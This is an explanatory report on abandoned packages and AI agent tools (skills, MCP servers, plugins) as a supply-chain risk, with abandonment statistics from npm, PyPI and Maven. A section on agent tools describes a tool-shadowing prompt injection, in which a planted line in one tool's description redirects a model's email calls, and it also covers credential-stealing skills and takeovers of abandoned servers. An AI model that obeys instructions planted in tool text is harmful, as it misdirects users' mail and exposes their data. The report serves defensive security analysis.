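# Abandoned AI Agents and Tools as a Software Supply Chain Risk

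## Software packages, agent tools and what abandonment means

A software supply chain is the series of people, accounts and services that code passes through between the person who writes it and the machine that runs it. Programmers usually build applications largely from parts that strangers maintain, often as volunteers, and some of those strangers eventually stop. AI agents now have a similar supply chain. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by calling tools, often with its user's permissions. It may read files, send mail, change a database or edit code. The tools come as plugins, skills and tool servers (together, "agent tools"), and many have outside authors. When an outside author stops maintaining a tool, it usually stays listed and installed, and it keeps whatever access its users gave it.

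Agents reach many of these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. The project that runs the standard counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Most research on abandonment, though, covers ordinary packages, which reach users in an older and simpler way.

### How a package reaches a user

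A package is reusable code that other software installs from a registry, a service that records package names and versions so that programs can find them. npm is the main registry for JavaScript and PyPI is the main one for Python; both also host the package files. Suppose a developer called Ines writes a small calendar package that finds times when everyone in a group is free. She keeps the source code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of every change, on a site such as GitHub. She then opens an npm account and publishes the package with one command.

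Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) described npm's publishing rules in *Small World with High Risks*. Whoever first publishes a package becomes its maintainer, can release every later version, and can give other accounts the same right. npm did not require a package to be linked to a public repository, and people who wrote the repository's code did not need publishing rights. A careful user who read Ines's repository might therefore have read different code from what npm delivered. Attackers have exploited this gap by targeting npm accounts and leaving the repository unchanged.

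A travel company now builds a booking site on Ines's package. Its developers list the package as a dependency and specify one exact version or a range, such as any release compatible with version 2. The installer downloads a version that fits, then does the same for everything that Ines's package depends on in turn. Zimmermann and colleagues, whose data end in April 2018, found that installing the average npm package meant implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, so the company has probably never heard of most of the people whose code it runs. JavaScript put no barrier between packages, so that code has the full privileges of the application. On a server, it can read files and use the network.

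When a project accepts a range of versions for a package, the next installation may bring in a newer release that nobody at the company chose. Developers can prevent this with a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, but fixes then also have to wait until somebody regenerates the file.

### The same calendar as a skill, a server and a plugin

Ines decides to offer her calendar to agents, and she has several formats to choose from.

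The simplest is a skill, a folder of written instructions that an agent loads to do a kind of task. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in the folder, which opens with a name and a description and continues in ordinary prose. Ines's file might tell the agent to check everybody's free hours before proposing a time, and to run a script in the same folder that reads the user's calendar. The agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup, reads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them, and opens the other files as needed. The version number is optional, and the format has no dedicated field for where updates come from or whether anybody still maintains the skill.

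A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, usually through MCP. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts involved. The host is the application that contains the language model, such as a chat program or a code editor. It creates a small connecting component, called a client, for each server. The client gets a list of tools from the server, the model picks one, and the client sends the call to the server, which does the work and returns a result. Ines's server might offer one tool that finds free time and another that books a meeting, each with a name, a text description and a specification of its inputs. Her server can be local or remote. According to Google Cloud's *MCP server overview*, a local server typically runs on the user's own machine, while a remote one runs on the provider's infrastructure and takes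 requests over the web.

"Plugin" has had two meanings. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to April 2024, were descriptions of remote services that OpenAI reviewed before listing. Today the word more often means a bundle. A plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can contain skills, further agents, tool servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments), according to Anthropic's installation guide. Ines could put her skill and her server into one plugin. If she declares that it needs other plugins, Claude Code installs those too.

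Users find agent tools through marketplaces, which are sites or catalogs that list them. Some marketplaces run servers for their users. Guo and colleagues found that others, such as MCP.so, mainly index what exists elsewhere. Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains that a Claude Code marketplace is only a catalog, which can point to plugins in outside repositories.

The MCP project added an official registry, in preview, in September 2025. For each server, the registry stores a name, instructions for starting the program, and a pointer to a package on npm or PyPI or to a remote address, but not the code itself, as described in Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. The namespace, the part of the name that identifies the publisher, corresponds to a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher has shown to be theirs. The registry leaves security scanning to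 the package registries and to the marketplaces that periodically copy its entries. Model Context Protocol (2025) called those entries "self-reported information". Volunteers can flag malicious entries for removal, but publishers are responsible for keeping their own entries up to date.

By the time Ines's calendar server has some users, she may have a GitHub account, an npm account, a web domain, a registry entry, and listings on marketplaces she never contacted. If she loses interest, nothing obliges her to close these or hand them over, and she would have to do so separately for each one.

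### What the calendar tool can reach

A calendar tool needs access to little besides the calendar, but it often gets more. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) compares skills with MCP and the old ChatGPT plugins and finds that a skill's reach depends mostly on the program that runs it. The same skill runs inside a sandbox, a closed environment, on Anthropic's programming interface, but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code unless the user turns on isolation. Without isolation, Ines's script can open any file the user can, including files that hold passwords and keys. The paper cites a campaign of malicious skills in July 2026 that collected login keys, cloud credentials and package-publishing tokens and had more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted. A skill that can write files can also edit the standing instructions that some agents load at the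 start of every session, so it can affect sessions that don't use it.

Local tool servers may also run with the user's own access to the machine. A remote server cannot open the user's disk by itself, but it receives everything the agent puts into a call and may hold a token that lets it act in an account the user has linked, here the calendar. Guo and colleagues found code that could call sensitive interfaces in 11.2% of the 8,060 MCP servers they analysed, and authentication services made up 43% of that group.

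The other difference from a package is that a language model reads part of the tool. The Model Context Protocol's page on tools describes them as controlled by the model, which finds and calls them based on its understanding of the situation. The page recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but the protocol does not require any particular way of asking. The model's choice depends largely on the tool's text description. A skill's text has even more influence, because its name and description go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model ranks above ordinary input, and nothing there marks them as written by an outsider. The model sees only the output of a skill's script, not its code.

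### What the user still depends on after the author leaves

Suppose Ines takes a new job and never opens the project again. How much her users still rely on her accounts depends more on how they get the tool than on whether it is a skill, a server or a plugin.

Some users downloaded the skill folder, or installed one exact version of the package, and have kept that copy. It will keep doing what it did as long as the other software it calls stays compatible. Whatever happens to Ines's accounts won't affect it until somebody reinstalls. However, the copy also won't receive fixes or be recalled. Li and colleagues note that copies of a skill persist in other repositories and on users' machines after a marketplace removes it.

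Other users have a link and fetch the files again, perhaps without knowing it. Version ranges and automatic updates work this way. By default, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces but not from third-party ones, so the same calendar plugin could be a standing link for one user and a one-time copy for another. A copied skill can also contain a link, if its instructions have the agent download a file or install a package each time it runs. These users depend on whoever controls the package name, repository or web address when the next fetch happens. Li and colleagues point out that the approval a user gives when installing a skill applies to the skill's identity, not to the content the user saw, so it also covers later changes.

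The remaining users connect to Ines's remote server and have no copy of their own. They depend on the machine, the domain, and somebody paying for both. If the payments stop, the calendar stops working, which at least alerts the users. It is worse if the address keeps responding under another owner. An entry in the official registry does not protect users from this. According to Model Context Protocol's page on remote servers, the registry checks whether a publisher controls the name but not whether it controls the address, even when the name contains a domain. Entries from different publishers can also point to the same address, so if Ines removed hers, the others would remain.

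### Abandoned, finished, deprecated and dormant

Silence from an author is weak evidence of abandonment. Ines's original package does arithmetic on dates and might need no change for years. *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes deprecated packages, whose developers have declared that maintenance is over, from inactive ones, which have gone quiet for longer than their own history would predict. It notes that some inactive packages are simply complete. Most of the inactive packages it found carried no announcement, so users have to guess. Users of one Python package that had gone a year and a half without a release asked its developers whether it was deprecated, but the reply didn't settle the question. Guo and colleagues found that about a fifth of MCP servers had not been updated for more than a year,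 and it is similarly unclear whether those are abandoned.

For security purposes, a package is finished if its owner has stopped changing it because it needs no changes but would still act on a report of a flaw. An abandoned package has no such owner, but it looks the same until someone reports a flaw. A remote service can never be finished, because someone has to keep it running.

Version numbers don't reliably show whether a package is abandoned either. Developers often judge a dependency by how far the installed version is behind the newest one, and an abandoned package can look up to date because no newer version will ever appear. In *MALTA*, Panter and Eisty (2026) distinguish lag that an update can fix from "terminal lag", where the upstream project has stopped and no update path exists.

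Deprecation at least puts a notice on the door. On npm, according to npm's *Deprecating and undeprecating packages or package versions*, a deprecated package disappears from the site's search results and prints a message when somebody installs it, but it remains available. Python's standard is finer. Its four labels, defined in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers*, have these effects:

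| Status | Meaning | New releases | Downloads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | The default | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deprecated | Obsolete, perhaps replaced by another project | Allowed | Allowed |
| Archived | The project expects no further updates | Blocked | Allowed |
| Quarantined | Generally unsafe, for example because of malware | Blocked | Blocked |

PyPI (2025) adopted all of these except "deprecated". A project with no explicit status counts as active, so if Ines had published her package on PyPI and then vanished, it would still count as active.

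A dormant tool is one that is still listed, installed or holding credentials although nobody maintains or watches it, whatever its author intended. Users can cause dormancy as well as authors. Claude Code groups plugins under the heading "Not used recently", and Anthropic suggests checking it for plugins that still add to startup time and to the text the model has to process. A user who forgot about Ines's calendar tool last spring may still be sending its description to the model every day. An agent can also be dormant if its operator has moved on and left it with working credentials.

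### Two different harms

Abandonment can hurt users in two ways, which Zimmermann and colleagues treat as separate threats. In the first, the code stays the same. Someone discovers a flaw, nobody repairs it, and an attacker exploits it in applications that still contain the code. The attacker needs no access to Ines's accounts, and the flaw may be in someone else's code that her package uses. In 2021, a serious flaw came to light in Log4j, a component of much Java software. Its maintainers patched it quickly, but Zhong and colleagues describe how inactive packages can delay such a patch from reaching the software that depends on them. Agent tools also age because MCP, the protocol they use, is still changing. Its July 2026 revision tightened the authorization rules and began retiring older features, with at least twelve months' notice. A server that nobody updates will miss any changes its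 author needed to make, and may eventually stop working with new clients.

The other harm occurs when a stranger gains control of a project and changes its code. The stranger may take over the maintainer's account or persuade a tired maintainer to hand over the project. Maintainers were persuaded in this way with the npm package event-stream in 2018 and the compression software XZ Utils, whose compromise was discovered in 2024. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (Mens and Decan, 2024) discusses both cases under abandonment. Users see what looks like an ordinary release from a name they know.

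Precautions against one harm can worsen the other. A lockfile that keeps out a stranger's release keeps out a repair as well. How the tool reaches its users matters too:

| Delivery | A flaw that nobody fixes | Control passes to a stranger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files copied once | Stays until the user replaces or repairs the copy | Existing copies do not change; a fresh installation may bring the stranger's version |
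| Files fetched again from a link | Stays, and the working link gives users no reason to look | The stranger's version arrives with the next fetch |
| Live remote service | Sits on a machine that users can neither inspect nor repair | The stranger answers the next call and receives what the agent sends |

With an agent tool, the stranger need not change the code. Whoever took over Ines's server could add a sentence to the booking tool's description, and models would read it the next time their clients fetched the tool list, which MCP allows to change over time. The protocol requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But a server that users trusted while Ines ran it keeps the same address under its next owner.

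## Three views of the risk from abandoned agent tools

Security researchers agree that a stranger could end up in control of a neglected tool like Ines's. They disagree about how new that danger is and how much it matters. Some see it as the same problem that software packages have, and want agent registries to adopt the defences that package registries already use. Others think agent tools are harder to protect than packages. A third possible view is that abandonment is a small part of the risk, or that nobody has measured it well enough to tell. Nobody argues for this view directly, so it has to be pieced together from findings that researchers published in support of other claims.

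These views overlap. Most authors write about the security of agent tools in general and treat abandonment as one issue among many, and some make arguments that support more than one view.

### The package problem again

The simplest argument is historical. The opinion piece *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* (Badlani, 2026) lists the controls that package ecosystems built after a long run of incidents: mandatory two-factor authentication for publishers, cryptographic signing, provenance attestations, coordinated disclosure of flaws, and paid stewardship. Agent registries were then built without these controls, although experience with the older ecosystems had already shown that "anyone-can-publish is not a trust model".

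Andrew Nesbitt, a specialist in package management, has a tighter argument. A skill can require packages from npm, PyPI and several other sources at once, and installing it runs the install commands for each of them on the user's machine. Nesbitt's *skills registry threat models* (2026) therefore calls a skills registry "a strict superset of a package-manager client". If that is right, the threats to packages apply to skills directly and not just by analogy. For example, if Ines's skill installs her npm package, anyone who takes over her npm account can reach the skill's users without changing the skill. Nesbitt's *package security problems for ai agents* (2026) adds that tool servers and plugins also travel through npm, PyPI and similar registries, so an npm rule about dormant accounts would protect many tool servers without a separate rule for agents. But a superset also contains things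 that the smaller set lacks, so the argument shows that package defences are necessary and leaves open whether they are enough.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) reached a similar position in *Context Matters* after analysing 238,180 skills. They write that many of the risks "mirror earlier software supply-chain problems", including abandoned projects, and they want skill marketplaces to "adopt established supply-chain defenses early". Three of the five defences they list apply directly to tools whose authors have left. Immutable snapshots are unchangeable copies of each skill kept by the marketplace, so users don't receive whatever now sits at the author's old address. Namespace retirement stops anyone else from registering a name that its owner has given up. Stronger authentication makes an unattended account harder to steal. The other two defences are scanning for passwords and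 keys left in published files, and clearer provenance.

Two of the three marketplaces that Holzbauer and colleagues examined sent users to GitHub for the files. This left some listings open to repository hijacking, in which a stranger gains control of the location a listing points to. The third, ClawHub, hosted the files itself and so depended less on addresses that someone else might take over. The researchers advised the other two marketplaces to do the same.

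The official MCP registry is little more than a year old. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of that registry, describes this formative period as "precisely when structural fixes are cheapest".

Abandoned packages were a known security risk long before AI agents arrived. In *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems*, Vaidya, De Carli and colleagues (2019) traced the security risks of npm and PyPI mainly to their scale, the dense connections between packages, and how common abandonment is. They reasoned that attackers may pick unmaintained packages in the hope that fewer people will look at a malicious change. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, from George Washington University's open source office (GW OSPO), includes "who maintains it when the author moves on" among the questions that open-source developers have faced for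 decades.

People who hold this view mostly admit its limits. Badlani calls the package supply chain understood but "not fully solved", and Vaidya and colleagues thought fully automated detection of malicious packages was "likely to be unfeasible". An agent registry that copies the package defences will also have their gaps.

### Agent tools are harder to protect

*Spooky Skills*, on ramimac.me, calls agent skills "the hardest form of supply chain artifact". The best-developed argument for a similar claim concerns tool servers and starts from the fact that a model reads them.

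A host program sends the model the user's request along with a single list describing every connected server's tools. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) showed that text in one tool's description can change how the model uses another tool. In their test, the description of a tool for adding numbers included a line about who should receive emails. When the user asked for an email to one person, the model passed a different address to the real email tool, even though the adding tool never ran. This attack, which Li and Gao call tool shadowing, worked in most of the combinations of host and model they tried, although one host, Claude Desktop, sometimes blocked the call. Newer models may resist it better.

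This matters especially for abandoned tools, because the model still reads the descriptions of a server that its user has forgotten. A new owner of Ines's server could interfere with that user's email even if nobody asked about the calendar again. By contrast, a hijacked package normally has to be installed or run before it can do harm.

Li and Gao overstate the problem when they add that such text "is not subject to static analysis", the automatic checking of code without running it, because their own screening program searches descriptions for suspicious phrases. But that search catches only crude wording. Li and colleagues, in their separate work on skills, give a deeper reason why the checking is hard. Databases have a reliable defence against input that is disguised as a command: the query and the user's data travel through separate channels, so the data can never become part of the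 query. Skills have no such separation, because the file consists of instructions and whatever the skill fetches while it runs arrives as text beside them. To tell a planted instruction from an intended one, a checker would need to know exactly what the skill is for, which a short description cannot convey.

The argument about remote services comes from the security company Koi, which investigated an abandoned meeting scheduler for Outlook after an attacker took over its web address. Microsoft had reviewed a small file containing that address, but Outlook loaded the content live from the address every time somebody opened the add-in. Koi wrote that there was no "static bundle to audit" and no "hash to verify". An add-in that is clean on Monday "can serve a phishing page on Tuesday", and it keeps the permissions that users granted to the original developer, which here included reading and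 changing email. Koi sells continuous monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that one review is not enough. An Outlook add-in is not an agent tool, but a remote tool server has the same weakness.

The MCP registry would not necessarily reveal the change. Its entries do not include the tools' definitions, so a server can alter what its tools do without altering its entry. Even when an entry does change, Kraishan writes, "the registry cannot distinguish a migration from a takeover". Unlike an ordinary software package, a remote server can change its behaviour without a release or an installation, so users have no chance to decline the change. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, instead contrasts ordinary software, where a compromise "affects the application alone", with a tool server, where it affects every agent that connects. This overstates the difference,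 because a bad release of a popular package also reaches every application that installs it.

Developers often copy a skill's folder from one repository into another, and the copy keeps no link to its source. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) calls the result "a software supply chain without a registry, versions or provenance". Seddik reconstructed the copying from repository histories and found that only about a fifth of copies followed a later change at the source. If Ines's skill has passed through four repositories before it reaches a user, that user has no practical way to learn that Ines has stopped maintaining it, or even that she wrote it.

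Koi argues that changes reach users too easily, while Seddik argues that they hardly reach users at all. Seddik recommends that platforms "distribute versioned references rather than copies", but Holzbauer and colleagues found that references that follow an author's name or address can be hijacked. The two recommendations are compatible only if each reference points to a single version whose content cannot change.

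Li and colleagues sort the difficulties most carefully, cataloguing nineteen ways of attacking skill users and what it would take to counter each one. They judge that platforms could counter the takeover of a skill's repository, including through an abandoned namespace, without changing the skill standard. They think the standard has to change to stop new content from inheriting the user's old approval. They have no settled answer for copies that persist after a marketplace removes the original. On this account, the known defences work against a stranger who is trying to take control of a skill but help much less after the takeover.

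### A small or badly measured part of the risk

Guo and colleagues took the inactivity of about a fifth of MCP servers as evidence of "a significant long tail of abandoned projects" and warned that inactive servers could become attractive targets for attackers. This reasoning is common, but three of its steps are doubtful: that an inactive project is abandoned, that people still use it, and that an attacker would choose it over the alternatives. The evidence against each step comes from researchers who do not dismiss abandonment, and some of them call it alarming in the same papers.

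Vaidya and colleagues, for example, treated any package without a release for twelve months as abandoned, and most npm and PyPI packages met that test. They said the measure was likely to overestimate abandonment, since many npm packages are only a few lines long and their authors may reasonably consider them finished. They did not try to separate finished packages from abandoned ones because they found the problem "ambiguous and ill-defined".

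Inactivity does not reliably signal bad code either. Kraishan's scanner found serious weaknesses about as often in servers whose repositories had changed in the previous 180 days as in those that had not. This gives sceptics some support, but it concerns flaws already in the code, not whether a stranger could take over the account. Repositories that their owners had formally archived did somewhat worse. The median repository in the census had changed only sixteen days earlier, so there were few old, inactive servers to compare. If abandonment is a small problem in this registry today, one reason may be that its entries are still new.

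There is better evidence for doubting that abandoned tools are widely used. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found that servers published by registered companies accounted for 45 million of 78 million MCP server downloads from npm and PyPI. Most servers in Kraishan's census had at most one GitHub star, and the typical skill that Holzbauer and colleagues found open to hijacking had a few dozen downloads. An attacker who took over an average neglected tool would apparently reach almost no users.

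Stein warns that the downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. They count installations, not calls, and they omit servers that users reach remotely, which are the ones that can pass to a new owner without users installing anything. An average can also obscure the few neglected tools that do have users. The Outlook add-in Koi reported was a single abandoned side project, and the attacker collected thousands of passwords through it.

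Most of an attacker's alternatives don't require an abandoned tool. Li and colleagues describe several. An attacker can publish a skill under a name that resembles a popular one and inflate its download count and ratings. In one campaign, the marketplace accepted uploads from any account more than a week old, which kept the cost of each attempt "near zero". Language models sometimes include the names of nonexistent packages in a skill's scripts, and attackers can register those names, which never had an owner. An attacker can also write a useful skill, wait until people have installed it, and then change it. Among older packages, Vaidya and colleagues note that attackers have also targeted "actively developed packages".

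Unlike these methods, a takeover gives the attacker an existing set of users who have already given their approval. Li and colleagues consider this its main advantage, because the attack then arrives as a routine update. The size of the advantage depends on the number of users, so the previous doubt applies here too.

Kraishan concludes that the most common serious weaknesses in MCP servers come from careless defaults, above all servers that accept connections without checking who is calling, and that better defaults in the software used to build servers would reduce risk with the least effort. The census found no server with overt malicious instructions in its tool descriptions, though the scanner would have missed disguised ones. Holzbauer and colleagues examined nearly 2,900 cases of skills that scanners had flagged and found only 0.52% still suspicious after comparing each skill with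 the project around it. These results suggest that malicious tools are rare, but neither study looked specifically for takeovers, so the results do not show that takeovers are also rare.

### Four questions on which the views part

The disagreement is over four questions that evidence could in principle answer. Few of the papers address all four, so several entries below extend a paper's argument to a question it did not raise.

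| Question | If this is the package problem again | If agent tools are harder to protect | If abandonment is a small part of the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much abandoned material do people still use? | A good deal, as with packages | A good deal, much of it in copies and remote connections that download counts miss | Little, because use is concentrated in tools that companies maintain |
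| Does takeover run through dormant projects or active ones? | Both, by the routes known from packages | Both, but dormant tools are more exposed than dormant packages, since users may keep a live connection | Mainly active projects, while other attackers publish new or cloned tools |
| Can detection tell a takeover from a routine change? | Partly, once registries record who published what | Rarely, because the change may be a sentence of text or happen on a remote machine | Not efficiently, because nearly all silences and changes are innocent |
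| Which remedies carry over from packages? | Most of them, and soon | Those for accounts and names, but not those for content that changes after approval | Those that guard against any publisher; special rules for abandoned tools would add little |

Most studies count projects, but measuring use requires counting people. One abandoned server with access to a company's mail is a more serious risk than a thousand that nobody uses. Downloads, stars and repository histories each capture a different part of use, but none of them shows how many agents are still connected to a given remote server.

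A package can also be popular and unmaintained at the same time, as event-stream was on npm. Vaidya and colleagues found no sign that popular packages were less likely to become dormant. Attackers who want users might well look for popular, unmaintained packages first and target an actively maintained project when they can't find one. A list of famous takeovers cannot show whether neglect raises the risk, because we would also need to know how many equally popular projects were neglected and never attacked.

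Detection is hard partly because harmless changes can look like takeovers. Kraishan counted 370 servers that had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name, and thinks most probably had ordinary reasons. If so, an alarm on every move would nearly always be false, and people would learn to ignore it. The check that Holzbauer and colleagues used could miss real takeovers, because it treats a skill as less suspicious when it fits the project around it. A stranger who has taken over the owner's account controls that project, and its honest history would make the skill look safer.

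The disagreement over remedies is fairly narrow. Kraishan wants the registry to record versions of tool definitions and to require the user's consent again when a tool uses a new remote host, and presents this as the path that package registries already took. Vaidya and colleagues proposed in 2019 that package managers warn users before installing an update to a package that had not been updated for a year. Both ideas depend on the user's program to show the warning or ask for consent, so a registry could not carry them out alone. Programs could also start without the registry, and Kraishan suggests that they remember the host and package fingerprint the user first accepted and tell the user when either one changes.

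## How many packages are abandoned and who still depends on them

Published estimates of the share of packages that are abandoned range from 15% to 61%. Much of the spread comes from differences in which packages researchers include and how long a package must be inactive to count as abandoned.

### From 61% to 15% on one registry

Vaidya and colleagues give the highest estimate, counting a package as abandoned if it had gone a year without a release. In the winter of 2018–19, that included about 496,000 of npm's 801,000 packages (61%) and about 74,000 of PyPI's 130,000 (57%). The estimate covers every package ever uploaded and treats finished packages as abandoned. About 28% of the npm packages didn't depend on any other package and had none depending on them, so many of these were probably exercises or experiments that hardly anyone would miss.

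In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (2025), Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues counted only clear cases of abandonment among widely used packages. They began with the 36,164 npm packages, out of about a million, that had reached 10,000 downloads in at least one month between January 2015 and December 2020. They dropped 940 that shared a repository with other packages, because they could not tell which package the activity belonged to, and 7,124 whose contributors had never recorded more than ten actions in any year. That left 28,100 packages.

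A package counted as abandoned if it met either of two tests. One was an explicit notice, which could take any of these forms:

- The owner had archived the GitHub repository, which makes it read-only and puts a banner on it.
- The README, the repository's front page, carried a "no maintenance intended" badge.
- The first ten lines of the README contained "abandoned", "deprecated", "no longer maintained", "no longer supported" or "unmaintained", and a manual check confirmed that the phrase referred to the package.

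If a package had several notices, the researchers used the date of the earliest one. They ignored npm's deprecation flag, which was introduced late in the study period and does not record when a maintainer set it.

The other test was inactivity after regular work. A package needed at least two years with ten or more events a year, counting commits (saved changes to the code), comments on issues and closed issues. Its contributors then had to be completely inactive for two years, and the last commit marked the date of abandonment. Miller and colleagues tried looser versions, but allowing even three commits a year brought in too many finished packages whose owners still turned up occasionally.

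The two tests together found 4,108 abandoned packages, or 15%. This is a lower bound, mainly because the inactivity test needs two years of evidence on each side of the last commit. Within a six-year window, it could only detect packages that stopped in 2017 or 2018. It also misses projects that dwindled for years before stopping, and the notice test misses maintainers who announced their departure on a blog. Another 7,124 quiet packages were excluded before the count. If all of them were abandoned, the share would rise to about 32%, still only around half of 61%.

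The two npm figures also measure different things. Vaidya and colleagues counted every package that had lapsed by a certain date, while Miller and colleagues counted packages that lapsed during a six-year period. The lower figure is more worrying for anyone choosing a dependency, because it covers packages that had looked healthy. The abandoned packages had about the same spread of downloads and GitHub stars as the rest, so careful vetting at the start would not have screened them out.

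### Java and Python packages

Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem*, studied releases from September 2014 to September 2024 on Maven Central, the main Java registry. They counted a library as abandoned if it had no release in the last two years of that period, and found that 206,768 of 403,048 libraries (51%) were abandoned. They excluded libraries with only one release, which probably lowered the share, since a library that never got a second release is likely to be abandoned.

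Most of the libraries that stopped publishing did so early. About a quarter of those created between 2015 and 2021 published their last release within a year of their first, and 40% to 48% did so within two years. In each year of that period, between 20.9% and 24.4% of all active libraries, regardless of age, published nothing after that year.

In Hasan and colleagues' data, at least one in nine libraries that went two years without a release later published again. About 26,600 came back after such a gap, while about 206,800 were silent at the end. Hasan and colleagues argue that a library rarely comes back after two years of silence, because only 6.6% of libraries ever had a gap that long between releases, but that percentage is out of all libraries, including many that never went quiet. *Beyond the Grave* (2026), a study of scientific software, cites earlier work that separates "sleeping"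 developers from "dead" ones and warns that activity counts routinely confuse the two.

For PyPI, Zhong and colleagues tried to reduce such errors by counting a package as abandoned only if its repository had gone a year without a commit and its next release was overdue, judging by its past schedule. To decide when a release was due, they averaged the gaps between past releases, giving the newest gap a weight of 0.6, the one before it 0.24, the one before that 0.096, and so on. If the last three gaps were three, three and six months, the next release would be due about 4.6 months after the latest one. In January 2023, 103,733 of 415,151 packages (25%) met both conditions. The researchers could match only 287,624 of the packages to a GitHub repository. If the rest could not meet the commit condition, the share among packages they could check was about 36%.

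Even this stricter rule includes packages whose owners have not abandoned them. Zhong and colleagues wrote to the developers of 2,000 inactive packages that had no announcement, and 118 gave usable answers. Somewhat over half said the package was deprecated. Developers who have abandoned a project are probably less likely to answer email about it, so the true proportion may be higher.

| Registry and packages counted | Rule for abandoned or inactive | Share |
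| --- | --- | --- |
| npm, all packages, winter 2018–19 | No release for 12 months | 61% |
| PyPI, all packages, winter 2018–19 | No release for 12 months | 57% |
| Maven Central, libraries first released since September 2014, over a year old, with more than one release | No release in the last two years | 51% |
| PyPI, all packages, January 2023 | No commit for a year, and overdue by its own release history | 25% |
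| npm, widely used packages with some recorded activity, 2015–2020 | Explicit notice, or two years of regular work and then two years of none | 15% |

Suppose Ines last released her date package eighteen months ago and fixed a typo in its repository last month. The package counts as abandoned under the first two rules in the table and maintained under the others. None of the rules tests whether she would still act on a reported flaw.

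### Estimating the exposed projects

Miller and colleagues next estimated how many projects were using the 4,108 packages when their maintainers abandoned them. They used World of Code, an index of nearly all public open-source code, to find every GitHub project that had ever listed one of the packages as a direct dependency, excluding copies of other projects. They found 2,046,047 candidates, but many had removed the package before it was abandoned, and others had adopted it only afterwards.

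Checking two million histories was too expensive, so the researchers drew 60,000 at random and examined each one as it stood on the day of abandonment. In 8,305 of them the dependency was there. Scaled up, that gives

8,305 ÷ 60,000 × 2,046,047 ≈ 283,000 exposed projects.

Most of these projects were themselves inactive or becoming inactive. Only 2,288 of the 8,305 had any commits after the abandonment. Scaling up the same way gives about 78,000 projects that were still active and might have needed to respond. On average, each abandoned package had 69 exposed projects, 19 of them active.

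Miller and colleagues were surprised that those numbers were so small for packages with at least 10,000 monthly downloads at their peak. GitHub often lists thousands of dependents for the same packages, but those lists include inactive projects and indirect users. About half of the exposed, active projects had no GitHub stars, and many were hobby projects or personal websites, though 8% had at least 100 stars.

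The estimate leaves out two large groups. One is companies that use abandoned packages in private code, which does not appear in public repositories. The other is projects that depend on an abandoned package through another package, and the researchers expect this group to be far larger. These projects can do little about the problem themselves. If a booking site uses a form library that uses an abandoned date package, the site's developers have to wait for the form library's maintainers to replace it. However, a few direct dependents can fix the problem for all the projects that depend on them.

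### What the exposed projects did

Miller and colleagues followed the 2,288 active projects until September 2023. By then 419 of them, or 18%, had removed the abandoned package, after an average of 13.5 months. The average covers only those 419 projects, so it doesn't show how long the others will wait.

To judge whether 18% is low, the researchers ran the same procedure on ordinary new releases of widely used packages and on releases that fixed a known security flaw. For a sample of each, they checked whether projects on an older version moved to the new one.

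| What happened to the dependency | Active projects followed | Share that responded | Average delay among those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its maintainers abandoned it | 2,288 | 18% | 13.5 months |
| It had an ordinary new release | 7,916 | 17% | 10.5 months |
| It had a release fixing a security flaw | 3,857 | 44% | 8.5 months |

Plain percentages like these are a rough guide, because the researchers could not observe every project for the same length of time. Users of a package abandoned in 2015 had eight years to react, while users of one abandoned in late 2020 had under three. Many projects also stopped all development partway through, so nobody can know whether they would have reacted. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, handles both problems. It counts a project only while it is under observation. After that, the project is "censored",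 meaning that it leaves the calculation without being counted as having reacted or not.

The method Miller and colleagues used, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, works out the share of projects that still have the abandoned dependency at time *t* as

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ),

where the product runs over each moment up to *t* at which some project removed it, *dᵢ* is the number that did so then, and *nᵢ* is the number still under observation just before. Imagine ten projects. One removes the package in month 6. Five more then go quiet for good, and in month 12 one of the remaining four removes it. A plain count gives two removals in ten. The estimator gives 9/10 × 3/4, so 67.5% still have the package and about a third have removed it.

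On these curves, projects dropped abandoned packages about as often and as quickly as they installed ordinary updates, and they installed security fixes sooner and more often. The estimator assumes that projects that became inactive would otherwise have behaved like those that stayed active. That is doubtful here, because developers who are losing interest in a project are unlikely to be maintaining its dependencies.

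The comparison also makes the response to abandonment look better than it was. Miller and colleagues excluded every project whose version range would have accepted the new release automatically. They report that version ranges handled 33% of ordinary updates and 70% of security fixes this way. Including these, about 45% of ordinary updates and 83% of security fixes reached the projects, compared with an 18% removal rate for abandoned packages. A lockfile can hold back an update that the range allows, so the 45% and 83% figures are somewhat too high. No setting removes an abandoned dependency automatically, so someone has to notice it, find a replacement and rewrite the code that used it.

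Projects that kept their other dependencies up to date were more likely to act within two years, as were those with signs of good project management, such as a license and contribution guidelines. Having more maintainers, having corporate contributors, and using tools that propose updates automatically showed no clear effect. Removal was faster when the departing maintainer had left an explicit notice.

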